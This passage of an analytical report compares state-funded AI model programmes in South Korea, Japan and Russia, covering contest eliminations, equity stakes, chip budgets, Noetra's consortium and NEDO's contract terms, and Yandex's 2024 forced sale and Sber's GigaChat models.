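Motif filed a formal objection, which it made public on 27 August. It asked for detailed scores, the experts' criteria and a reassessment, but said it was not trying to re-enter the contest. It also asked whether the user tests had been blind, because people who knew which model came from SK Telecom or LG might have favoured a familiar brand.

The ministry replied that the participants had agreed to the criteria and that it had announced them publicly. It had raised the weight of usability within the expert assessment from 10 points to 15 because it wanted models that people would use (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung had already said that Motif had outstanding technology but did somewhat worse on usability and applicability. He praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments, and Upstage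 for putting its model into the web portal Daum and working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI.

The ministry has a point, since Abu Dhabi's Falcon models show that a state can fund models that score well for years without attracting many users. But a telephone company with millions of subscribers will deploy almost any model more widely than a start-up that joined the competition in February, so wide deployment is weak evidence of a model's quality. The state gave too much credit for distribution if it wanted to find the best developer, but the result makes more sense if it wanted a supplier for ministries and factories.

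The ministry promised a decision within 15 days. Motif's elimination stood, and the same three teams remained at the end of September. But the objection had some effect on the debate about the project. On the day the objection became public, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether rules from a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months. In October an official responsible for the third evaluation said the ministry was talking to the remaining teams about the faults people had found in the second.

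The dispute was more awkward because Bae had run LG AI Research until he became minister in July 2025, and LG went through in August with the lowest index score of the four. President Lee Jae Myung's first senior secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo, came from Naver Cloud. No public evidence shows that either man influenced the scoring, and Naver's elimination in the first round counts against the idea that connections protected a company. LG had also done well in January, and the ministry rated its second model highly for reliability and risk management. But the ministry cannot easily dispel the suspicion of favoritism while it keeps the team scores secret. Publishing them would somewhat embarrass the losing companies, which is the ministry's stated reason for withholding them.

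### A second project, with shares

Ryu announced the frontier project to reporters on 2 October. He said that the government and the companies both thought the race had changed in kind after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The ministry had asked companies and experts whether contestants in the existing competition could catch up if they simply received more GPUs, and they told him that the country had to pool its resources. Some of the companies had an interest in that answer because they could expect to receive the pooled resources.

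The two projects will run side by side:

| | Foundation model project | Frontier project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | June 2025 | March 2027 (planned) |
| Who gets support | Three teams now, two from February 2027 | Winner or winners of a new, open bidding round |
| What the state gives | GPUs and data, without taking shares | About 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), in return for shares |
| Chips | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s per team | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips |
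| Goal | Originally 95 per cent of the leading models' performance; increasingly, models for particular industries | A model close to the best Chinese open ones |

The frontier project has a more modest goal than its name suggests. In an interview in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim for equality with the richest American companies, but he thought state and private money together could produce something comparable to China's top models, which would solve many problems. Those Chinese models are free to download, so South Korea would be paying billions of dollars for something close to what it can already have. It would gain the ability to make the next model itself if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, and it would know what went into the training.

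According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), about 3.9 trillion won is for the chips and 0.8 trillion for training data. The September budget proposal listed the chip budget more precisely as 3.85 trillion won, or roughly $285,000 per chip. By Mensch's rule of thumb of $50 billion per gigawatt, 10,000 chips at three kilowatts each would cost $1.5 billion, about half the Korean figure. The gap is large enough to need explaining, even though memory has become scarce and expensive and the Korean sum may cover more than hardware.

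The data budget is for about a trillion tokens of high-quality text and other material, as 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Even Abu Dhabi's small Falcon3-7B was trained on 14 trillion tokens. At nearly $600 per million tokens, the Korean purchase makes sense only as a specialized supplement to ordinary web text, which costs far less.

Bae first planned to give the frontier work to the two finalists of the existing contest. He told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that he dropped the plan because each would have received ten times as many GPUs as before, which would have looked like favouritism. So the ministry opened the bidding to others and replaced grants with equity. 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists single companies, consortia and special purpose companies (firms set up for one project) as possible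 bidders. Motif and Naver can therefore try again. The ministry is still considering some advantage for the finalists, who entered the contest expecting to be the national team.

Equity also gives taxpayers a share of any profits. And it means that the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which is outside the ministry, will examine the investment. The bank may ask harder questions than a panel of AI experts about who will buy the model.

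### How much the state would own

The government has not set the size of its stake or decided whether to create a special purpose company. The stake will depend mostly on how much private investors contribute. Ryu has spoken of them matching a state investment of around 5 trillion won. If that means an equal amount at the same price per share, the state would own half of a new company.

*배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha used a larger figure for private funding in parliament, 11 trillion won on top of 5 trillion from the state. On those numbers, the state's share would be about 31 per cent. It would be smaller if the partners received shares for contributing existing models and staff. If the state instead bought into an established company, its share would depend on that company's valuation. Any of these holdings would probably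 be far larger than the French state's holding in Mistral, but no published plan specifies whether the Korean government would get board seats or a veto.

Park worried that a company with 16 trillion won of capital would have a monopoly, and that the government would pressure businesses to supply the 11 trillion. He also asked who had made these decisions. Bae replied that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the president's office and finance officials, but that nobody had kept minutes of some of the meetings (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). This is a sparse record for a $3.5 billion investment, particularly one for which the minister's former employer is an obvious candidate.

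Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The money for the frontier project is to come through the new Future Response Fund, as 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September. The fund was the most contested part of the budget. The parties cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to 조's *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (2026), which gives no separate figure for the frontier project. A deep cut to the project looks unlikely, because it accounts for half of the science ministry's total AI budget, which stayed at about 9.4 trillion won.

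The ministry had planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipient around February 2027, when the existing contest is due to narrow to two finalists. That leaves bidders about two months to form a consortium and raise trillions of won.

### The Public Growth Fund and public demand

Korean AI companies can also get public money from the Public Growth Fund, which the government launched in late 2025. The fund combines state and private finance and is to invest 150 trillion won over five years in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries. It helps a whole industry to grow, unlike the ministry's contests, which choose developers. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related companies by the end of November and plans over 10 trillion for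 2027. These sums exceed the state's part of the frontier project, but "AI-related" is a broad category and the money includes financial support other than direct investment.

Neither kind of money creates customers. After the budget vote, people in business and universities urged the government to buy Korean AI as well as pay for its development (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Mensch makes the same demand in France. The ministry has started with "AI for Everyone", a programme that will offer the public chatbots and agents that run on Korean models. Its 2027 budget is 250 billion won, or about $18 for each of the 10 million daily users it will have capacity to serve. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT won the work in August.

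The programme's budget covers renting about 2,000 B200s, twice as many as each team in the foundation contest has for training. The programme could quickly give Korean models a lot of users. Whether people keep using them will depend on how the models compare with ChatGPT, which South Koreans can use instead.

### One developer or several

Unlike other kinds of state support, a contest with deadlines has rules that end weak projects, which Seabright thinks governments are bad at doing. The ministry dropped three teams in eight months. Canceling a grant to Naver, one of the country's best-known companies, would have taken far more courage in an ordinary year. Backing several teams also reduces the state's risk of choosing the wrong one. All four models in the second round made the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the ministry said the gap to the world's best had narrowed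 since the first round.

Elimination also does damage. Ryu conceded that the competition "created a stigma" for the losers. A start-up that the state has publicly rejected may find it harder to win customers or raise money, even if distribution was the reason it lost. The state also stops supplying chips to companies that may have used them best, as it did with Motif.

The contest does spread resources too thinly, as critics usually complain, but this explains less than they suggest. The three remaining teams have about 3,000 chips in total. If the ministry had given them all to one developer, it would still have had fewer than Mistral used for Large 4, which trails several Chinese models. The new project differs from the old one mostly in having more money. Divided among three teams, its 10,000 new chips would give each about 3,300, close to Mistral's number and of a newer generation. That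 might support three developers at roughly Mistral's level, but probably not one that matches the best Chinese models, which is Ryu's target. Concentrating the chips seems more likely to achieve that.

It is a riskier one, however. Bae has said that failure could seriously affect the whole economy, and a project seen that way will be very hard to stop. A joint company would also have rivals on its board, and they might put their own products first, as CII's private shareholders did. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage each have their own model to sell, and a partner that supplies much of the capital will expect a say in what the company builds. Private investors can also put their money elsewhere, as Samsung did when it led Mistral's funding round in September. Japan has accepted similar risks by moving towards a single national company.

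Keeping both Korean projects is harder to justify. Bae argues that industry doesn't always need a huge frontier model, and that a smaller one can be cheaper, faster and more secure. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model as soon as a good one exists, which would leave the two winners of the older contest with little to do. Both could be right for different customers, since a factory may want a small model that runs on its own machines. But developers can usually make small models by training them on the output of large ones, so a successful frontier company could supply that market too. The finalists will be able to join the frontier project or concentrate on industry. If both join, the ministry will have little reason to keep two projects.

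## Japan: from compute subsidies to one national company

Since February 2024, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has helped dozens of companies pay for computing power through its GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) programme. In June 2026, the ministry also chose a single company, Noetra, to build a national foundation model for robots and factories. Noetra could receive up to 1 trillion yen (about $6 billion) of public money over five years.

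### GENIAC

METI runs GENIAC with NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial research. Developers propose models in response to NEDO's public calls. If NEDO accepts a proposal, the programme helps the developer find processors and subsidizes their use for about half a year. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) lists three completed cycles, the last ending in March 2026, and a fourth with 16 projects.

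The first cycle had 10 developers, including the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, and very large cloud companies supplied the computing power. It ended with public presentations and awards for technology, contributions to the community and the presentations themselves, according to METI's *Final Presentation Session Held for GENIAC Cycle 1 Developers!* (2024). METI listed 19 participants in the second cycle, including Preferred Networks, an AI company that also designs chips, and Stockmark, which makes language models for businesses. METI also introduced funded developers to possible customers. Unlike South Korea's contest, GENIAC did not make the developers compete to keep their chips.

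Some recipients trained large language models from scratch. In 2024, Stockmark and a subsidiary of Preferred Networks each released one with 100 billion parameters. The subsidiary reported that its model, PLaMo-100B, was competitive with GPT-4 on tasks specific to Japanese. GPT-4 was by then a year and a half old, but this was still a good result for the compute used. Training PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate, a third of what Abu Dhabi had used for Falcon-180B the year before.

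Other recipients adapted foreign models. ABEJA, a Tokyo software company, built its second-cycle models by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a practice the South Korean contest's rules would have forbidden. Many developers built models for specific industries. Second-cycle projects covered cars, drugs, animation and tourism, among other fields, and in the third cycle the business-card company Sansan worked on a model that reads documents (METI, 2025).

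METI's plans suggest that GENIAC did not give Japanese companies a base model they wanted to build on. The plan for evaluating the national project, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), sets a first goal of matching the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. That goal would make little sense if a GENIAC model already matched them. But GENIAC was also supposed to train engineers and produce specialized models, and it may have done better at both.

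### Noetra and its 44 investors

Noetra's original name translates as "Japan AI Foundation Model Development". The telecommunications group SoftBank leads the company with Sony, NEC and Honda. SiliconANGLE (2026), drawing on a Nikkei Asia article of 12 April, reported that SoftBank and NEC would develop the AI and Honda would be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles. Noetra planned to hire about 100 AI engineers.

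By its launch on 16 July, Noetra had 44 investors. They include the carmaker Honda's steel suppliers, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, three machine-tool companies, and Japan's three largest banks. Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, two developers that GENIAC had funded separately, also invested. None of the 42 investors Noetra names is a government body. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each hold more than 10 per cent, according to a report republished by the crypto exchange MEXC, but the exact shares are not public.

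Many of Noetra's engineers are on secondment from companies and institutes that still employ them. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public laboratory, lends staff to Noetra and runs a separate research programme with universities in Japan and abroad.

Noetra specialises in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles. Such a model has to handle images, video and sound as well as text, and eventually properties like heat and wear. METI chose this field because Japanese manufacturers are strong in it and hold factory data that nobody can collect from the web. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the launch audience that this data was a national treasure, as 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports. He also said the infrastructure for physical AI should be built in Japan, though Nvidia has a commercial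 interest in this because it sells the chips.

### The money and its timetable

METI announced on 30 June that it would provide 387.3 billion yen, about $2.4 billion, for the project in the financial year to March 2027 (Jiji Press, *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*). The 1 trillion yen total reported in *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* (News On Japan) is an upper limit. Under NEDO's call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), the first contract runs only to March 2028, and NEDO can cut the budget or stop the work after a review.

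METI plans to check progress every quarter. Every second check is a fuller review by outside experts, who decide whether to approve the next budget request or release the money. The published schedule has an awkward gap:

| Date | Planned step |
| --- | --- |
| By March 2027 | A first reasoning model, for AI agents and Japanese text |
| April 2027 | Construction starts on Noetra's own computing centre |
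| March 2028 | The first contract ends |
| June 2028 | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors start work |
| By March 2029 | A model that handles text, images, video and sound |
| By March 2031 | A model that also understands space and physical properties |

The government will therefore have to decide, three months before the main computer starts, whether to renew the contract. Until then, Noetra will rent computing power from providers in Japan, so the reviewers will have some models to judge. But they will have little evidence of what the company can do with 27,500 processors, and by then the state will have spent too much on the centre to withdraw easily.

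The planned computer is large for a state-backed developer, with about seven times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4 and nearly three times as many as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project. By the rule of thumb that Mistral's Arthur Mensch gave French lawmakers, 27,500 chips at three kilowatts each would cost about $4 billion over five years, or roughly two-thirds of the trillion yen. The chips will be two years further from the leading edge when they start running, since Nvidia already calls Rubin its latest generation.

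### What the state owns

GENIAC subsidizes a developer's own project, whereas NEDO commissions the work from Noetra and takes rights in return. Japanese law normally lets a company keep the inventions it makes under a government research contract, but NEDO does not apply that rule to Noetra's part of the project. NEDO's special contract terms, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), require Noetra to hand over patents, copyrights in programs and databases, and designated know-how free of charge.

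NEDO will also own any equipment that Noetra buys for the project if it costs at least 500,000 yen (about $3,100) and has a legal service life of at least a year. That would include the Rubin processors if Noetra buys them with project money, as 台灣產經新聞網 reports. NEDO and Noetra will decide during the project what happens to the equipment afterwards. Computing power that Noetra rents will still belong to the provider.

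These rights are stronger than those France has over Mistral's work, but they leave two gaps. The contract terms do not mention model weights, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. Noetra can also apply for an exclusive licence to use the intellectual property, normally for up to five years, which is hard to reconcile with NEDO's stated aim of preventing any one company from monopolizing the results.

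The project's other rules partly fill the gaps. Noetra must provide at least one trained model a year to Japanese developers, and NEDO's one-page summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, says the weights will be published within Japan while the project is still running. It is unclear how NEDO would keep widely shared weights inside the country. If it limits access to companies that sign an agreement, Japan will have a shared industrial model that is less open than Falcon or Mistral's Large 4.

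METI also wants at least 80 per cent of state-supported Japanese companies working on physical AI to use the model by the year ending in March 2031. A company would count as a user even if it only used synthetic data that the model had generated. Because METI funds these companies, it could probably reach 80 per cent without showing that any of them preferred Noetra's model to a foreign one.

### Why METI chose one company

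NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the project's basic plan from March 2026, makes the official case. It argues that a globally competitive model needs more GPUs than one private Japanese company could afford. It also warns that foreign export controls could decide whether there is a market for a general-purpose model, and that manufacturers need a model they can trust with their factory data. Because Japan imports most of its fuel, NEDO also doesn't want foreign developers to determine how much electricity Japanese AI consumes.

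The plan came three months before the American withdrawal of Anthropic's models, though METI happened to announce its choice of Noetra on the day the United States lifted the controls. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, has cited a similar risk to explain the company's purpose. In remarks carried by Asia Times, he imagined a factory stopping because a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the use of the AI running its production line.

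That could happen to a factory that uses a closed model over the internet, but many Japanese developers build on open-weight models they have already downloaded. Noetra's model would protect them against the slower risk that foreign developers stop releasing good weights, though it would still run on American chips.

The argument about scale is stronger. If METI had divided 27,500 processors equally among GENIAC's 16 current projects, each would have received about 1,700. That is more than each team in South Korea's foundation contest has, but less than half the number Mistral used for Large 4.

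METI is keeping GENIAC for specialized models, which developers could eventually build on top of Noetra's. GENIAC's fourth cycle began in 2026, and the programme now funds robot models too. One project, starting in October, is developing a two-legged humanoid with five-fingered hands for factories and warehouses (NEDO). Whether developers of specialized models switch to Noetra's will depend on Noetra keeping up with Qwen and its successors, which are free.

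The terms of the call also partly determined the choice of one company. NEDO accepted only proposals that covered the entire programme and gave applicants about four weeks to submit them. Nikkei Asia reported the new company's creation ten days before the deadline. Any qualified Japanese company could apply, but few could have assembled a rival group in the time allowed.

### Consortiums of large companies

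Japan has a long record of such ventures, with mixed results. Between 1976 and 1980, the government and five electronics companies ran a joint research project on chip manufacturing, and Japanese companies later overtook American ones in memory chips. Japan Display has been less successful. Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi formed it in 2012 from their small-screen businesses, with money from a state-backed fund, and it made a loss in each of the eleven financial years to March 2025.

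The chip project had an easier task than Japan Display, because its partners shared early research and then competed with their own products. Japan Display had to sell screens against rivals that kept improving theirs. Noetra resembles the chip project in that its investors can adapt the shared model privately. But a foundation model becomes outdated much faster than a manufacturing technique, so Noetra, like Japan Display, also has to keep pace with foreign competitors.

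Critics of consortiums usually worry about slow decisions and divided loyalties, and NEDO evidently did too. Its selection criteria included whether the applicant had a clear decision-maker, could reassign staff regardless of which company they came from, and could let talented outsiders join midway. These criteria are sensible, but satisfying them on an application form doesn't prevent an employer from later recalling its best engineer.

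Getting manufacturers to share data may be the harder problem. Fanuc and Yaskawa both invested in Noetra, but they compete in industrial robots, so each has good reason to train a private version of the model on its own data and keep the result. If every manufacturer does this, the shared model will lack the factory data that was supposed to set it apart from foreign models. METI supports the collection of robot data through an industry association, AIRoA. This should help, but companies are unlikely to give AIRoA their most valuable records.

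Many of Noetra's investors could also become its customers, but its launch statement didn't mention any promised orders. Some of Aleph Alpha's investors promised it orders as part of its 2023 funding round. *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026) describes how high Tamba has set the stakes, which will make the project difficult to end. If a review goes badly, METI has no second team to turn to, unlike South Korea's ministry when it dropped Naver.

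### SoftBank's two sides

SoftBank Corp., the telephone company that leads Noetra, belongs to SoftBank Group, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The group owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that stake was worth about $55 billion, roughly nine times the most that Noetra can expect from the state. The two SoftBank companies also have a joint venture with OpenAI, SB OAI Japan, which sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses.

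SoftBank can reasonably argue that the two interests fit together. It already sells many companies' technology, and a Japanese customer might use ChatGPT in the office and Noetra's model in the factory. It had also been training its own Japanese language models through a subsidiary that Tamba ran. Few other Japanese companies have both that experience and large data centres.

Still, SoftBank would gain far more from OpenAI's success than from Noetra's. It could hurt Noetra without sabotaging it, by assigning its best people elsewhere or being slow to promote Noetra's model to customers who might buy OpenAI's. Reports conflict on whether Tamba has left SoftBank. Stan writes that Tamba left to run Noetra, while 中财网's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), published the same day, describes him as still a SoftBank executive.

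SoftBank may also be a supplier. Its chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, said it would provide Noetra with AI infrastructure. NEDO's terms allow Noetra to charge the cost of renting computers to the project, so some of the public money could go to SoftBank, Noetra's leading investor, as rent. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the new processors will go to Sakai, near Osaka, where SoftBank has been turning part of a former Sharp factory into a data centre, though Noetra has not named the site. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) describes Foxconn, Sharp's Taiwanese parent company, as a likely infrastructure partner.

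The state's rights are the best protection against this conflict. SoftBank cannot easily shelve a model whose weights other Japanese companies already have, and Sony, NEC and Honda have no comparable reason to favour OpenAI. But NEDO cannot make SoftBank try harder just by owning patents and processors. The two businesses could overlap as early as March 2027, because Noetra's first model is for AI agents and language, the market where SB OAI Japan already sells OpenAI's products.

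## Russia: Yandex and Sber

Russia's two leading AI developers are Yandex, which runs the country's most popular search engine, and Sber, the country's largest bank. Yandex had a Dutch parent company until 2024, when Russian buyers took over the business under rules the Russian government had written. Sber was majority state-owned long before it made AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in Russia, and the US government has barred exports of advanced chips there since 2022, so Russia has already lost the access to American models and chips that other governments fear losing.

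### Yandex under its Dutch parent

Arkady Volozh and Ilya Segalovich launched the Yandex search engine in 1997. Its parent company, Yandex N.V., was registered in the Netherlands and listed on Nasdaq in 2011. Foreign investors therefore owned much of a company that handled Russians' searches, e-mail, maps and taxi rides, which worried Russian officials. In 2009 Yandex had already given Sberbank, as Sber was then called, a golden share that let it block the sale of a large stake.

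In 2019 a bill in the Russian parliament proposed capping foreign ownership of companies like Yandex at 20 per cent. Its backers later raised the cap to 49 per cent, which would have left existing shareholdings unchanged. But bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share* says investors still feared a state takeover.

Yandex responded that November by proposing a new body, the Public Interest Foundation. *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure* reports that 11 Russian citizens would run it and that it would take over the golden share. Sberbank gave up the share for €1. The foundation could stop any investor, or group of related investors, from acquiring more than 10 per cent of the votes. It could also veto certain decisions, such as the sale of important intellectual property.

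The foundation was formally independent of the state. But according to sources of the newspaper Vedomosti, cited in Meduza's *So we aren't shaken* (2019), Yandex had negotiated the changes in detail with Putin's administration, and the Kremlin had approved them. The state thus gained a near-veto over Yandex without buying any shares. It could probably stop a foreign takeover, but the golden share gave officials no say in what Yandex built.

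### The sale of 2024

This arrangement lasted just over two years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex's shares, and in June the European Union sanctioned Volozh. The parent company could no longer raise money in the West while it owned a large Russian business, and its foreign ventures struggled to find customers or partners. Later that year, it sold its news service and home page to VK, a state-controlled internet company, and began looking for a way to leave Russia altogether.

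On 5 February 2024 Yandex N.V. announced that it would sell its Russian business for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion. The Russian authorities require foreign owners to sell for at least 50 per cent less than the market price. Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles* puts the whole group's average market value over the previous three months at 918 billion roubles, and the assets for sale brought in more than 95 per cent of its revenue. By that measure the discount was about 48 per cent. The authorities presumably applied the rule to an appraiser's valuation, since Yandex's share price was not a very good guide to its worth.

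The buyers paid partly in cash and partly in the parent's shares. The final totals in the table come from Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses*. Subtracting the second payment from these totals gives the first.

| Closing | Stake sold | Cash | Parent's shares handed over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | About 68 per cent | About $2.6 billion | 67.6 million |
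| July 2024 | About 28 per cent | About $180 million | 94.9 million |
| Total | The parent's entire holding | $2.8 billion | 162.5 million |

The buyers paid $2.8 billion in cash across both closings, though The Moscow Times' *Yandex Parent Company Fully Divests From Russia* (2024) gives that figure as the price of the final stake. They paid the last instalment in Chinese yuan, outside Russia. They also handed over about 45 per cent of the parent company's outstanding shares, so the remaining shareholders ended up with a much larger portion of the company, which the sale had made much smaller.

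The main buyer was Consortium.First, an investment fund headed by Yandex's Russian managers. Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion* lists those behind the purchase as up to 50 managers, the oil company Lukoil, and businesses belonging to investors Alexander Chachava, Pavel Prass and Alexander Ryazanov. Chachava is a venture capitalist, and Ryazanov is a former deputy head of Gazprom, the state gas company. None of the buyers was under Western sanctions at the time, which made it easier for the seller, a Dutch company, to take their money. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, welcomed the sale. He noted that the Russian management would remain the main owner and said it was important that the company kept operating in its field.

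### What left with Nebius

The parent kept a data centre in Finland, about 1,300 employees and four young businesses: Nebius, which sells cloud computing; Toloka, which prepares training data for AI; Avride, which develops self-driving cars; and TripleTen, an online school. It then renamed itself Nebius Group. A person close to the deal, quoted by Nordot, called the low price of the Russian assets "the price of freedom". The EU had lifted its sanctions on Volozh by then, and he became the group's chief executive.

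Russian Yandex kept the rights to all the technology and gave its former parent, Nebius, only limited permission to use some of it, according to the state news agency TASS. The Russian buyers also got the search engine and nearly all the revenue. Nebius gained access to Western investors and Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy computing power from Nebius for $17.4 billion over several years, more than three times the price of the entire Russian business.

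### Why this was not nationalization

Private buyers acquired Yandex, and the seller received billions of dollars. The Russian state bought no shares. The Kremlin could have used harsher methods. In July 2023 Putin had put the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under temporary state management by decree, which Yandex's negotiators would have known.

Even so, the parent had little choice. Russian rules cut the price roughly in half, officials had to approve the buyers, and The Moscow Times' *Yandex NV Says Completed First Phase of Russian Divestment* (2024) notes that Russia also imposed steep exit taxes on Western companies. "Forced change of owner" describes the deal better than "nationalization" or "sale", though some of the pressure came from Western sanctions. Without them, the parent might have kept the business and put up with the golden share.

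It is harder to say how much control the Kremlin gained. Under the old structure, officials had to work through a veto and a board with foreign members, and the company was subject to American and Dutch law. Now all of Yandex's important owners and managers depend on the goodwill of the Russian authorities, who can influence the company without owning any of it.

### Sber and GigaChat

The state is tied more directly to Sber than to Yandex. The state holds 50 per cent plus one share of the bank through its National Wealth Fund, and the bank's chief executive, German Gref, is a former economy minister. Sber launched its GigaChat models in April 2023.

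Sber can fund AI for years without a grant from the finance ministry. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) cites experts who estimated that its newest model cost 4 billion to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $70 million) to develop. Even the higher estimate is less than half a per cent of the bank's 2024 profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles.

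The new model, GigaChat 4, came out on 26 November 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Sber designed it to work as an agent that can run for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. A smaller version needs only one or two graphics processors (Сергеева, *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4*, 2026), so companies can run it in their own offices.

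### How the models compare with foreign ones

Sber compared GigaChat 4 with Mistral's Large 4 and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. According to the ITWeb press release *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), GigaChat 4 scored 86 points in Russian conversation, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and tied for first place on general tasks with a smaller DeepSeek model, at 87 points.

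The press release is less specific elsewhere. It gives GigaChat 4's programming score, 85, but not its competitors' scores. For agent work, the model's supposed speciality, it gives only the improvement over the previous version. It places GigaChat 4 in the leading group on the overall measure, which usually means that another model scored higher. The comparison also leaves out every American model. But Sber has published the weights, so outsiders can run their own tests. If they confirm these results, GigaChat 4 will be a serious rival to Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China.

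Yandex took a different approach with Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it released in September 2026. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them at a time, so it needs little computing power to run. According to Yandex's own results, reported in CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ* (2026), the model tied with a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics, beat a larger Nvidia model at writing code, and beat one of DeepSeek's models on factual knowledge. These were all base models, which their developers had not yet turned into assistants. The results suggest that Yandex's engineers are good at making small models perform well, but they are limited evidence of how well Yandex would do at the frontier.

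Yandex trained Alice AI Foundation LLM on 18 trillion tokens, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). Training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate, roughly a twelfth of what Abu Dhabi used for Falcon-180B in 2023. Mistral's 3,800 chips could do this training in about a day. Yandex plans to build later reasoning models and agents on top of this model, which will require more computation.

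### Chinese weights

Russian developers have also built on Chinese open-weight models. Yandex disclosed in early 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and T-Bank, another large Russian bank, has used Qwen for its models. In December 2024, Putin ordered the government and Sber to develop cooperation with China on AI.

Yandex's previous closed model, Alice AI LLM, had three times as many parameters as the new one and seven times as many active parameters, according to CNews. Those ratios imply about 240 billion parameters, with 21 billion active. One of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models has 235 billion, with 22 billion active. The similarity suggests that Alice AI LLM may have been built on Qwen3, but a developer can copy a model's dimensions and still train it from scratch.

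Yandex says it built Alice AI Foundation LLM from scratch without foreign components. If so, the model would meet the requirement in South Korea's contest that teams train all the weights themselves, which Naver was eliminated for failing to meet. Sber describes GigaChat 4's architecture as its own. This is a weaker claim, because an architecture is only the design of the network. Training from scratch would matter most if Chinese companies stopped publishing new weights, because a developer that can make its own base model would be less affected.

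### Chips and staff

American sanctions make it illegal to sell Russia the best AI chips, but some still arrive. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server normally holds eight processors, so the shipments could have contained nearly 8,900, more than twice as many as Mistral used for Large 4.

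It isn't known who ended up with them. If one developer had received them all, it could have trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Large models are therefore still possible in Russia, but sanctions make chips harder to obtain and maintain. A company that buys through intermediaries can't reliably plan a data centre years ahead, the way HUMAIN and Noetra are trying to.

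Many engineers have left as well. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year, although most still worked for Russian companies. Russia also lost the 1,300 people who stayed with Nebius. *The Kremlin* (2026), from the Indian think tank Gateway House, counts 38 Russian AI companies and finds that state-backed funding for start-ups has continued despite sanctions and the brain drain. That funding will have a limited effect if the people who could use it have left the country.

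### Orders from the Kremlin

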